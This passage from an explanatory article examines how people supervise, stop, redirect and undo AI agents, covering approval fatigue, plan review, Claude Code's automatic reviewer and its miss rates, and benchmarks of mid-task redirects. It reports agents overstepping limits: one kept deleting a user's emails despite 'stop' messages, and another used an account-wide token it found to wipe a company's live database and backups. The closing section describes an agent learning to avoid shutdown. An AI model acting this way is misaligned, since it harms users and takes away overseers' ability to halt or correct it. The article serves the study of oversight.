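Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a figure of 97.1% for the coding agent Kiro, from a one-week sample.

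These rates don't prove that people are careless. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones still approves 99.9%. The same product's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which is more informative, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

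The experiment has two weaknesses. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. And each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the researchers controlled for this, those who clicked through prompts fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50. Anthropic also used the result to argue for its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

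People do much better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. But players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about a third of the commands, far more than in ordinary work. Some also scored well by refusing too many commands. Although 35% caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

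People who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. They can't tell from the final code whether the agent uploaded a password while working on it.

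Working with agents may not be the only reason people review less carefully. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects adopted coding agents. Their reviews of each other's code became faster and more permissive, but so did reviews in projects without agents.

Fatigue can also lead people to turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

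### One person and many agents

So far, each person has had one agent to watch. Suppose instead that someone supervises $N$ agents in rotation and needs 10 seconds to look at each and understand what it is doing. The person then looks at each agent once every $10N$ seconds. If a harmful action becomes final 30 seconds after its first sign, and the person needs 5 seconds to stop it after seeing it, they have to look at that agent within 25 seconds of the first sign. With these invented numbers, the chance of catching a problem in time falls quickly as $N$ grows.

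| Agents | Attention per agent | Seconds between looks | Chance of a look in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20 | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 100 | 25% |
| 20 | 5% | 200 | 12.5% |

If each agent causes one such problem a day, the person stops an average of 2.5 problems a day, whether there are 5, 10 or 20 agents. Once the rotation takes 25 seconds, each extra agent adds one problem a day that nobody stops.

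People also have to answer agents that have finished. If an agent works for $L$ seconds and the person then spends $r$ seconds reading the result and writing the next instruction, one person can keep $1 + L/r$ agents busy. That is 2 agents if the agent works for 45 seconds and the reply takes 45 seconds, and 10 if the agent works for 45 minutes and the reply takes 5 minutes. But someone who runs 10 agents this way spends all their time replying to agents that have stopped, so they have no time to look at the ones that are running.

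Permission prompts also add up when one person supervises several agents. Giri and Raina report that permission prompts preceded 15.8% of Kiro's tool calls. At the rate of 150 calls an hour estimated in the first section, one agent would produce about 24 prompts an hour, and ten agents would produce one every 15 seconds. The person would reach the fiftieth prompt after about two hours with one agent, but in less than 13 minutes with ten.

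If an alarm identified the right agent, the person would not have to check the agents in turn and could again respond in seconds, however many were running. But this works only for problems the alarm can detect. Bainbridge also asked who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working, since operators stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time.

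## How can a person stop, redirect or undo a running agent?

How a person can act on a problem they've noticed depends mostly on the scaffold, which determines when the agent waits for approval, when a message reaches the model, and which old versions remain available afterwards. A person can step in at five points, listed here in the order they occur.

| Point of entry | What the scaffold must do | What the person sees | What stays possible in a long run |
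|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Hold every action until the person accepts the plan | A list of intended steps | Little, unless a changed plan needs new approval |
| Approval gate | Hold certain actions, one at a time | One proposed action | Refusing any action that reaches the gate |
| Message | Store it and add it to the model's next input | Often a note that the message is waiting | A redirect at the next boundary |
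| Cancellation | Receive the signal without involving the model, and end the running operation | Ideally, confirmation that the run has ended | A halt, if the operation allows one |
| Undo | Keep old versions, or delay the final effect | A history, or a list of pending changes | Reversing whatever the system saved or delayed |

### Reviewing the plan

Showing a plan in advance can widen the intervention window because the user can spot a harmful action earlier. Suppose an agent's ninth step deletes a folder the user still needs, and each step takes 10 seconds. A user who watches only the actions has a few seconds at most between seeing the delete command and losing the folder. If the plan lists the deletion, the user can take as long as they like to read it, and has another 80 seconds to object once the agent starts. A longer plan can show more harmful actions in advance.

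Reviewing a plan before it runs gives the user extra time to intervene, but this helps only if the plan mentions the harmful step, the user recognises it as harmful, and the agent then follows the plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype built around plan review. The agent writes its plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the list or ask for changes, and nothing runs until they press "Accept". If the agent has to change the plan partway through, it needs the user's approval again.

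These plans were short, though, with a median of two steps on a set of everyday web tasks. The median successful task took 114 seconds, with a new event about every 5 seconds, so a two-step plan covered roughly twenty events. Users can learn the agent's general approach from such a plan, but not most of its clicks.

Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour each, running three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They often edited plans to add their own preferences, and many found that the agent followed the plans faithfully. Changes they made during a run worked less reliably. In a larger test with 162 research questions, a second model simulated the user. The agent's success rate rose from 30% to 52% when the simulated user had notes on how to solve each question. But the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck, and it supplied the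 final answer in 18% of tasks, so the improvement can't be attributed to plan review alone.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review separately. In the study, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half could edit the plan before it ran and, independently of that, about half could approve, correct or replace each action during the run. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. The table gives the percentage of runs with a correct result for three of the tasks and for all six together.

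| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Check actions only | Edit plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Setting and changing an alarm | Sound | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| All six tasks | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped an exchange. A few participants fixed this by editing the plan. In the alarm task, participants' edits damaged a correct plan. In the travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have caught that error by reading the plan, and success rose only among participants who could check the agent's actions.

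People were also bad at telling which plans to trust. Depending on the group, only 3 to 27% judged the flawed plans correctly. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because He and colleagues counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, even though one such plan led to a correct result 78% of the time without help. The currency plan is better evidence, because it failed every time for people who couldn't edit it, yet only 11 to 20% of them distrusted it.

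GPT-3.5 is far behind current agents, and the flaw in the currency plan came from a formatting rule that the participants had only just learned. But better models probably won't make the flaws in a plausible plan easier to spot, since the errors that remain will be harder to see. Reviewing a plan seems useful for correcting what the agent is trying to do, but much less useful for predicting what will go wrong as the agent carries it out.

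### Approving single actions

An approval gate shows the person a specific action just before it happens, so it can catch errors like the wrong itinerary. The scaffold has to decide which actions to hold. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action in advance. File uploads are labeled always irreversible and need the user's approval, while scrolling is labeled never irreversible and goes ahead without it. Clicks are labeled possibly irreversible, so a separate model decides whether each one needs approval.

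Google's developer guide *Computer use* describes a similar arrangement, in which a safety system can mark each proposed action as allowed, blocked or needing confirmation. The developer's application has to enforce these decisions. Newer Gemini models also attach a short reason to each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination," which a user can judge more easily than a pair of screen coordinates.

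Half of the participants in the Magentic-UI study saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted an approval step before payments. Four asked for a third option besides yes and no, so that they could change the plan when asked for approval. With only yes and no, a person can prevent an action but has to redirect the agent some other way.

The gate also has to come early enough. OpenAI advises developers to treat typing sensitive information into a form as already sending it. A web page can read text as the agent types it, so a gate on the "Submit" button may come too late.

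### A gate inside a batch

The calls in a batch can be approved or blocked individually. In Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, described in the first section, Claude's script pauses whenever it calls a tool that the developer's application runs, and the application can check the call before running it.

Suppose the script pays 20 invoices, one after another. Claude has committed to all 20 payments, so the commitment horizon is 20 actions, but the application can show each payment to a person before making it. If the person objects to the thirteenth, the application returns an error message instead of making that payment.

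This arrangement has some awkward limits:

- The error message goes to the script, and Claude reads only what the script prints at the end. If the script skips failed payments and prints a total, Claude may not find out that anyone objected.
- Claude typically retries a call that nobody answers within about four minutes, so the application needs to remember a late refusal, or the same payment may come back.
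- If the script makes all 20 calls at once, the application has to answer them in a single reply. The person then has four minutes for everything, or 12 seconds per invoice, and one doubtful invoice holds up the other 19.
- A redirect such as "pay only the overdue ones" still has to wait until the script ends.

A developer can avoid these problems by marking the payment tool as one that scripts can't call. Anthropic says that tools needing immediate user feedback between calls are a poor fit for scripts.

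The script pauses only because the tool runs outside the script's environment. A script that does all its work inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where code can't access the rest of the computer, never has to pause for the application. In the setup OpenAI recommends for operating a computer, the application receives a whole script and runs it in an isolated browser or desktop. The script might click a hundred times before the application gets any output.

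OpenAI leaves permission rules, time limits and cancellation to the developer. Its sample code stops after 20 responses from the model, but this doesn't limit the length of each script. If the developer hasn't built a way to end the script, the user can only wait or shut down the environment. A sandbox limits what the script can reach, but it doesn't protect the money in a real bank account if the browser inside the sandbox is logged in to that account.

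### Putting an automatic reviewer at the gate

Approval fatigue makes a human gate weaker the more often it appears. Auto mode in Claude Code replaces the person at most gates with another model. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, it works like this:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them later through version control.
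2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent can't talk the reviewer into an approval, and neither can text that an attacker has planted on a web page.
3. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the case again at greater length.
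4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user has to decide.

The reviewer treats several commands joined together as one action. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer judges the script's contents. It therefore accepts or refuses either one as a whole.

Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for the full review, in percent.

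| Error | Quick check | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Allowed an action that went beyond the user's request (52 real cases) | 6.6 | 17 |
| Allowed an attempt to leak data (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The longer review makes auto mode much less annoying and somewhat less safe. If an hour's work sent 150 harmless actions for review, the longer review would wrongly block fewer than one on average, compared with about 13 for the quick check. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

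These rates come from a reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, and may have changed since. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode where mistakes would be very serious. When the reviewer misses something, the user gets no prompt and has to notice the problem unaided before they can stop the agent or undo the damage.

### The inbox that kept shrinking

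Typing "stop" to an agent may not stop it. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, found this out in February 2026 while using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can control through messaging apps. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the scaffold replaces the earlier conversation with a summary to make room. The summary left out her instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting emails in bulk.

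At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and ended the run there, according to *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026). *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Yue later called the incident a "rookie mistake".

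Within about a minute, Yue noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent. The agent was running a series of separate commands, so it had many chances to read a message between them. The attempt to stop it failed because the signal didn't reach the executor.

Yue's messages probably failed because of how OpenClaw sorted incoming messages. Before a code change titled *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, its documentation listed the command /stop and a few single words, such as "stop" and "abort", as ways to cancel a run directly. Yue's longer messages weren't on the list, so OpenClaw would have treated them as ordinary conversation. According to an older version of the documentation, which survives in a derivative project called openskynet, OpenClaw by default held ordinary messages until the current run ended. Yue's settings aren't known, but if she used the defaults, the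 single word "stop" would probably have cancelled the run, even though her three more explicit messages didn't.

Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that also accepted "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", with or without exclamation marks. This covers the messages Yue sent, but no list can include everything a worried person might type.

The default handling of ordinary messages sent during a run has also changed, according to OpenClaw's help page *Steering queue*. If the agent has requested five tool calls in sequence and a message arrives during the first, OpenClaw lets that call finish, skips the other four, and passes the message to the model with a note of what it skipped. If the five calls started in parallel, OpenClaw waits for all of them to finish before passing on the message. The user can also click "Send now" to interrupt a running tool, if the tool supports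 it.

Asking an agent to stop in ordinary language still doesn't confirm that anything has stopped. The /stop command is handled separately and reports the outcome, but Openclaw Newsletter (2026) lists a fix for a bug that made it do nothing during a long compaction. If a user interrupts OpenClaw while it is waiting for a background command it started, only the waiting ends, and the command keeps running until someone stops it separately.

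### Nine seconds

A working halt would have saved most of the emails in Yue's inbox. In April 2026, however, a coding agent did its damage in a single action. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane.

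The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and one request deleted them all in nine seconds. A 30-hour outage followed. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup while its customers reconstructed their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data after two days.

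The agent's commitment horizon here was a single action, the shortest possible. The window was at most nine seconds, and probably zero, since nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone could have cancelled the request once Railway had received it. Even the fairly quick person in the first section's example, who needed nine seconds to step in, would have been too late. A gate before the deletion or a limit on the agent's access could have helped. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own write-up, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent had found an access token on the user's computer that was valid for the entire account.

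Railway already had another safeguard, which gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume if they had deleted it through its website. Deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway support thread about a different loss that month, an employee told a customer that the 48-hour period applied only to the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended it to deletions requested by programs.

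### Undoing the work afterwards

*Delayed deletion* lets a person intervene after the agent has acted. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how Railway marks the volume with a deletion date, emails the administrators, and permanently deletes the data if nobody cancels within 48 hours. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, this lengthens the window for intervention from 9 seconds to 48 hours.

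A delay helps only if someone notices the action before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening and nobody reads the email over the weekend, the data is gone by Monday morning. The delay must also cover every route to the same result, as Railway's website and the requests programs sent to it showed, and the backups as well as the original.

Railway also offers *staged changes*. It collects proposed changes to a project, displays the differences, and applies nothing until someone presses "deploy". This resembles plan review, but the reviewer sees the exact changes instead of a description of them. An agent could work this way for an hour, and a person could check the result once. However, staging adds little if the agent can press "deploy" itself, and it doesn't suit tasks where the agent needs to see one change take effect before choosing the next.

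A *saved state* is a copy made before or during the agent's run, such as an earlier version of a file. Restoring it also discards any good work done since, which can be a lot if the copy is old. PocketOS's backup, for example, was three months old. A saved state covers only what the system copied. Several people in the Magentic-UI study wanted to go back to an earlier step and rerun the task from there. That would work for a list of recipes, but it wouldn't cancel a pizza order the agent had already placed.

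When the system can't restore the old state, a person or agent can try a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the earlier one. Someone can refund a payment, cancel a booking or send a correction. Each leaves something behind:

- A correction doesn't make the recipient forget the first email. Some email programs hold a message for a few seconds before sending it, but after that the sender depends on the recipient's goodwill.
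- A payment may be recoverable while the bank is still processing it. Afterwards, getting it back may require the recipient's cooperation, and a fraudster won't cooperate.
- If a robot cuts the wrong cable, someone can replace the cable, but the machine it powered has already gone off.

For actions like these, the window closes when the agent acts or soon after, so the protection has to come beforehand as a gate or a delay.

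### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a robot immediately can cause an accident. If someone cuts the power to a flying drone, it falls. A robot arm without brakes may sag under its load, and a gripper that needs power to grip will drop what it is carrying. The pendulum balanced on a cart in the second section will fall if its controller stops sending commands.

Engineers therefore treat stopping a machine as a movement that has to be planned. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brakes the machine in the same way but leaves the power on so that it can hold its position. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, whichever is safer on that machine.

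A controlled stop takes time and space. If a delivery robot moves at 2 metres a second and slows by 2 metres a second every second, it needs one second and one metre to stop. If the signal takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the robot travels another 0.6 metres before it starts braking. Braking harder would shorten the distance but might throw off the load. In the timing condition, $t_{\text{effect}}$ includes both the signal delay and the braking time, so a robot can receive a halt before it reaches an obstacle and still hit it. After the halt, the rest of the robot's action chunk is stale, and it should observe again before it moves.

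Software can have the same difficulty. If a user ends a program while it is transferring money between two accounts, the money may have left one without reaching the other. Databases prevent this with *transactions*, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. To halt safely, the system then either finishes the transaction or reverses it.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of *high-risk* systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or act as safety components in certain products. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar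 procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The reference to a safe state means that cutting the power isn't always enough. But the article sets no time limit for the halt and doesn't require every action to be reversible. An assistant that tidies an inbox or writes code is usually not high-risk, so the rule would probably not have covered Yue's agent or the one at PocketOS.

Under the Act's original timetable, the duty applied from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whether the duty already applies to hiring and credit systems depends on whether the postponement became law, but on either timetable it doesn't yet apply to AI in regulated products.

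## Do current agents follow instructions that arrive mid-task?

Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw probably sat in a queue while the agent kept deleting. Even when a message gets through, a redirect is harder to carry out than a halt. To redirect, the agent has to process the message, decide which of its completed work is still valid, undo the rest, and continue.

Zhang (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, gives the example of a coding agent that is changing an API, the set of commands through which other programs use a piece of software. Partway through, the user asks it to keep the existing API and change only the code behind it. The agent can still use what it has read of the project, but its plan is obsolete, and it has to reverse any edits it has made to the API. Starting from scratch would waste the reading, but if the agent just continues under the new instruction, it may leave the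 old edits in place.

### Interrupting a web agent

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built InterruptBench, a test based on 165 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. They had Claude Opus 4.5 split each task into a faulty first request and a later message that corrects it, and they checked the results by hand. The later message can be an *addition*, which supplies a missing detail, a *revision*, which corrects a wrong one, or a *retraction*, which drops a requirement the user no longer wants.

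The agent first works on the faulty request to the end. If that takes 15 actions, the test replays the first 9 of them (60%, the default), delivers the message, and lets the agent continue from wherever the website now stands. Zou and colleagues then plot a success curve,

$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\tau_i \le k],$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\tau_i$ is how many actions the agent takes after the message before it completes task $i$ as finally requested. $SR(10)$ is therefore the share of tasks completed within ten actions of the message.

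On additions, Opus 4.5's success rate was about 50% after 10 actions and 55% after 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. About nine in ten of the eventual successes came within the first 10 actions, probably because following a message often takes only a few steps, such as correcting a field and reading the new result. Of the Opus addition runs still unfinished after 10 actions, only about one in ten succeeded in the next 20. On revisions, Opus took an average of 7 actions in the tasks it completed and almost 18 in those it failed.

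Zou and colleagues also ran each task without sending the message, but still judged the result by the final request. The table shows success rates in percent, first without the message and then with it, calculated from their paired counts. The last three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
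| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

Success depended almost entirely on the mid-task message when it revised the task, but much less when it retracted a requirement. Every message was supposed to be essential, yet Opus completed 30% of the retraction tasks while still following a requirement the user had meant to drop. In many of these tasks, therefore, the requirement can't have changed the right answer.

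The comparison doesn't include a run in which the agent had the full, correct request from the start. Opus failed 45% of the addition tasks, but these figures don't show how many it would have failed without interruption.

An agent can receive a message mid-task without following it. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user told it to start from a place called Randyland instead. The agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent changed the field and had the site recalculate the route before answering.

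### Extra tokens and broken runs

When the user added a requirement, the average number of actions changed by less than one, but the agents wrote more. The increase ranged from 38 tokens per task for Qwen3 to 1,699 for Haiku, which was 44% more than Haiku wrote without the message. Over 90% of Haiku's extra tokens went into tasks that it failed with or without the message. When the user dropped a requirement, Opus took 8 fewer actions and wrote about 1,060 fewer tokens per task.

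Sometimes the agent succeeded without the message and failed with it. This happened in 1 to 5 of the 165 tasks per model for additions, at most 2 for revisions, and 5 to 10 for retractions. It looks rare partly because the agents completed so few tasks without the message. With retractions, Opus failed 6 of the 50 tasks it completed without the message, and Mistral Large 3 failed 10 of 21. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, since an agent doesn't always get the same result when it repeats a task.

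Zou and colleagues also tested sending three messages in a single run. Opus completed 42% of these tasks. DeepSeek did slightly worse with three messages than with two. The researchers interpret this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is a single task.

### Does it matter when the message comes?

In an appendix, Zou and colleagues sent the message 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the way through the original run. Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks with the earliest message and 57% with the latest. They conclude that strong models build on the work they have already done, while that work hinders weaker models.

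The evidence for this is thin. Opus's gain was 16 tasks, and Sonnet moved the other way, from 47% to 42%. The trend for weaker models is even less certain because the published table appears to contain copying errors. Haiku's results at the three later positions match DeepSeek's on every website, and Mistral's results at 80% match Qwen's. Between Haiku and DeepSeek, Haiku's figures are probably the wrong ones, since they put it at 28% for messages at the 60% mark, where it scored about 38% in the main experiment. The remaining evidence for the weaker models is that DeepSeek fell from 30% to 24% and Qwen from 32% to 28%.

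### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A message can also arrive while the model is still reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. For each mathematics or programming problem, they let the model finish reasoning, cut the recorded reasoning at a point between 10 and 90% of its length, inserted some text, and had the model continue from there. Each of the three kinds of interruption they tried had its own typical failure.

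In a *hard interrupt*, the inserted text closed the reasoning so that the model had to answer. Accuracy was usually higher the later this happened. But after early interrupts on hard problems, some answers were up to ten times their normal length because the model kept reasoning inside the answer. In programming tasks, it reasoned in code comments. Wu and colleagues call this *reasoning leakage*. Closing the reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for a halt by the executor.

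In a *soft interrupt*, the model received a request such as "Please answer faster". Two of the three main models generally complied, with little loss of accuracy on easy problems. On hard problems, they sometimes abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, a failure called *panic*, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

The third kind, an *update*, changed the problem itself and is the closest to a redirect. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. Roughly 80% of the errors came from *self-doubt*, in which the model didn't trust the update. In one task, the problem gave scores from 0 to $y$, and the update corrected the range to 1 to $y$. The model reread the original statement, noticed the conflict, and began to question the correction.

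Wu and colleagues reduced self-doubt by adding a few sentences in the model's own voice, in which it states that it has verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on two easier sets of mathematics problems and shrank it on the harder mathematics and programming. It could be dangerous in an agent that reads web pages, because distrusting unexpected instructions also helps protect the agent against text planted by an attacker.

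Most of the models were small and open-weight, because commercial services don't let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning. They also had no tools, so the only thing they could undo was their own conclusions.

### Newer agents

The models in InterruptBench are now several versions old. Later tests use other tasks, so their success rates can't be compared with InterruptBench's, but agents still have trouble with redirects. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 on desktop work such as video editing. Both models did best when the user gave a specific correction and worse when a message interrupted the work and forced a new plan.

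*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on 181 web tasks in which the user's wishes change partway through. For example, a user looking for a flight might add "Only consider nonstop flights" after seeing the first results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash each met every requirement in about 43% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 37% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 28%.

They also scored the agent's behaviour just after each change, and judged it appropriate 67 to 69% of the time. This first reaction only weakly predicted the outcome. Opus 5.5 satisfied an average of 68% of the new requirements when it had reacted well and 63% when it hadn't. A user who sees the agent respond sensibly to a message therefore still needs to check the result.

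*DynaRev* presented 30 tasks, all with additions, both as one complete request and in stages, a comparison that InterruptBench lacks. When the request came in stages, 32% of the results were better, 28% were worse and 40% were the same. Much of the failure on additions may therefore come from the difficulty of the tasks.

Changes that replace or withdraw something appear to do more harm. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 125 tasks either directly or through a conversation in which the user kept changing the requirements. The models got 58 to 64% of the tasks completely right when given them directly, and 18 to 26% after the conversations where the requirements changed most. The changes lowered scores more than the length of the conversation did. In a control test, the average score was 0.78 out of 1 for direct requests, 0.73 after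 conversations without changes, and 0.47 after equally long conversations with changes. These changes all came before the agent delivered its answer, so the drop reflects old requirements left in the conversation more than unfinished work.

A scaffold can help by restating the goal. The *DynaRev* team tried several ways of handling a change with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| What the scaffold did at each change | Requirements met (%) | Steps |
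|---|---|---|
| Added the message to the conversation | 65 | 50 |
| Merged all instructions into one current request | 72 | 45 |
| Cleared the conversation but kept the browser as it was | 65 | 54 |
| Cleared the conversation and restarted the browser | 59 | 60 |

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that an unclear mid-task message can lead the agent to restart and discard finished work. It suggests telling the agent in the message that it doesn't need to restart.

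### How much success survives a change?

The most careful measure of recovery comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*. They stop a coding agent partway through a task, save its files and history, and continue twice from the same point, once with no change and once with a change that matters to the task. Their *conditional retention rate* is

$$\text{CRR} = \frac{\text{successes in both continuations}}{\text{successes in the unchanged continuation}},$$

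with weights that make each kind of change count equally. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of unchanged continuations and 25% of changed ones, and its retention rate was 30%. Claude Fable 5.1 retained 26%. None of the 17 agents retained more than 35%.

Changes that arrive late in a task hurt the strongest agents most. Astra's rate of succeeding both ways was 20 percentage points lower when the change came at one of the three latest positions than at one of the three earliest. Opus 4.5 showed the opposite pattern in InterruptBench, perhaps because a coding agent has more finished work to reconsider late in a task than a web agent does.

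These figures make redirects look harder than they are, for three reasons. Only three of the twelve kinds of change concern what the user wants or tells the agent, while the others include a colleague's edits and an expired session. An agent can also fail for skipping a required recheck of the project, even if its code is right. And an agent wouldn't always succeed in both of two continuations even if nothing changed in either. Still, when a hidden requirement came to light mid-task, 13 of the 17 agents never succeeded both ways, and the best did so 16% of the time.

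Some failures would be hard for a user to spot. In one case, a colleague added a feature while GPT-5.6 Sol was working. The agent used the feature at first but later removed it, and all 39 of the original tests still passed. In another, a cancellation arrived after the agent's action had taken effect outside the project. The agent compensated for the effect but failed a check of whether it had preserved the rest of the work.

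### The wait before the message

All of these agent tests deliver the message at a boundary, so they don't measure how long it waits behind a batch. In *DeskCraft*, for example, the software stores the message until the next call to the model. The success curve in InterruptBench starts only once the agent has the message.

Suppose a user writes "wrong size, get the large" after the third of ten actions in a batch. The agent carries out the other seven actions before it reads the message, and one of them may place the order. $SR(k)$ starts counting only after those seven actions, so an agent that recovers within two actions of reading the message would score very well, even if it had already ordered the wrong size and the user had to return the shirt.

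Position along a run is also a poor measure of which stage of the task an agent has reached. *DynaRev* sent changes at a set stage, such as the end of the first search, and the gap between the earliest and latest agents to reach it was typically 36% of a run. A message at the 60% mark may therefore reach one model before its search and another after it, which makes comparisons between models in InterruptBench less exact.

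Tests of voice assistants come closer to measuring the delay between a user's instruction and the agent's response. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), users speak while the agent's tools run for 5 to 60 seconds, and the benchmark records how long the agent takes to stop talking after an interruption. However, a booking or payment may continue in the background after the agent stops talking.

Real messages can also be less helpful than the ones in these tests, which nearly always contain a clear new fact. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, a user asked for an update to a README file, the introductory notes of a software project. When the agent started running installation commands, the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

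## Can an agent learn to avoid being interrupted?

The agents in the last section often recovered badly from a redirect, but nothing in those tests gave them a reason to prevent one. An agent that learns from rewards may learn to avoid situations in which people stop it if it receives less reward whenever they do.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, and still cares more about the boxes outside.

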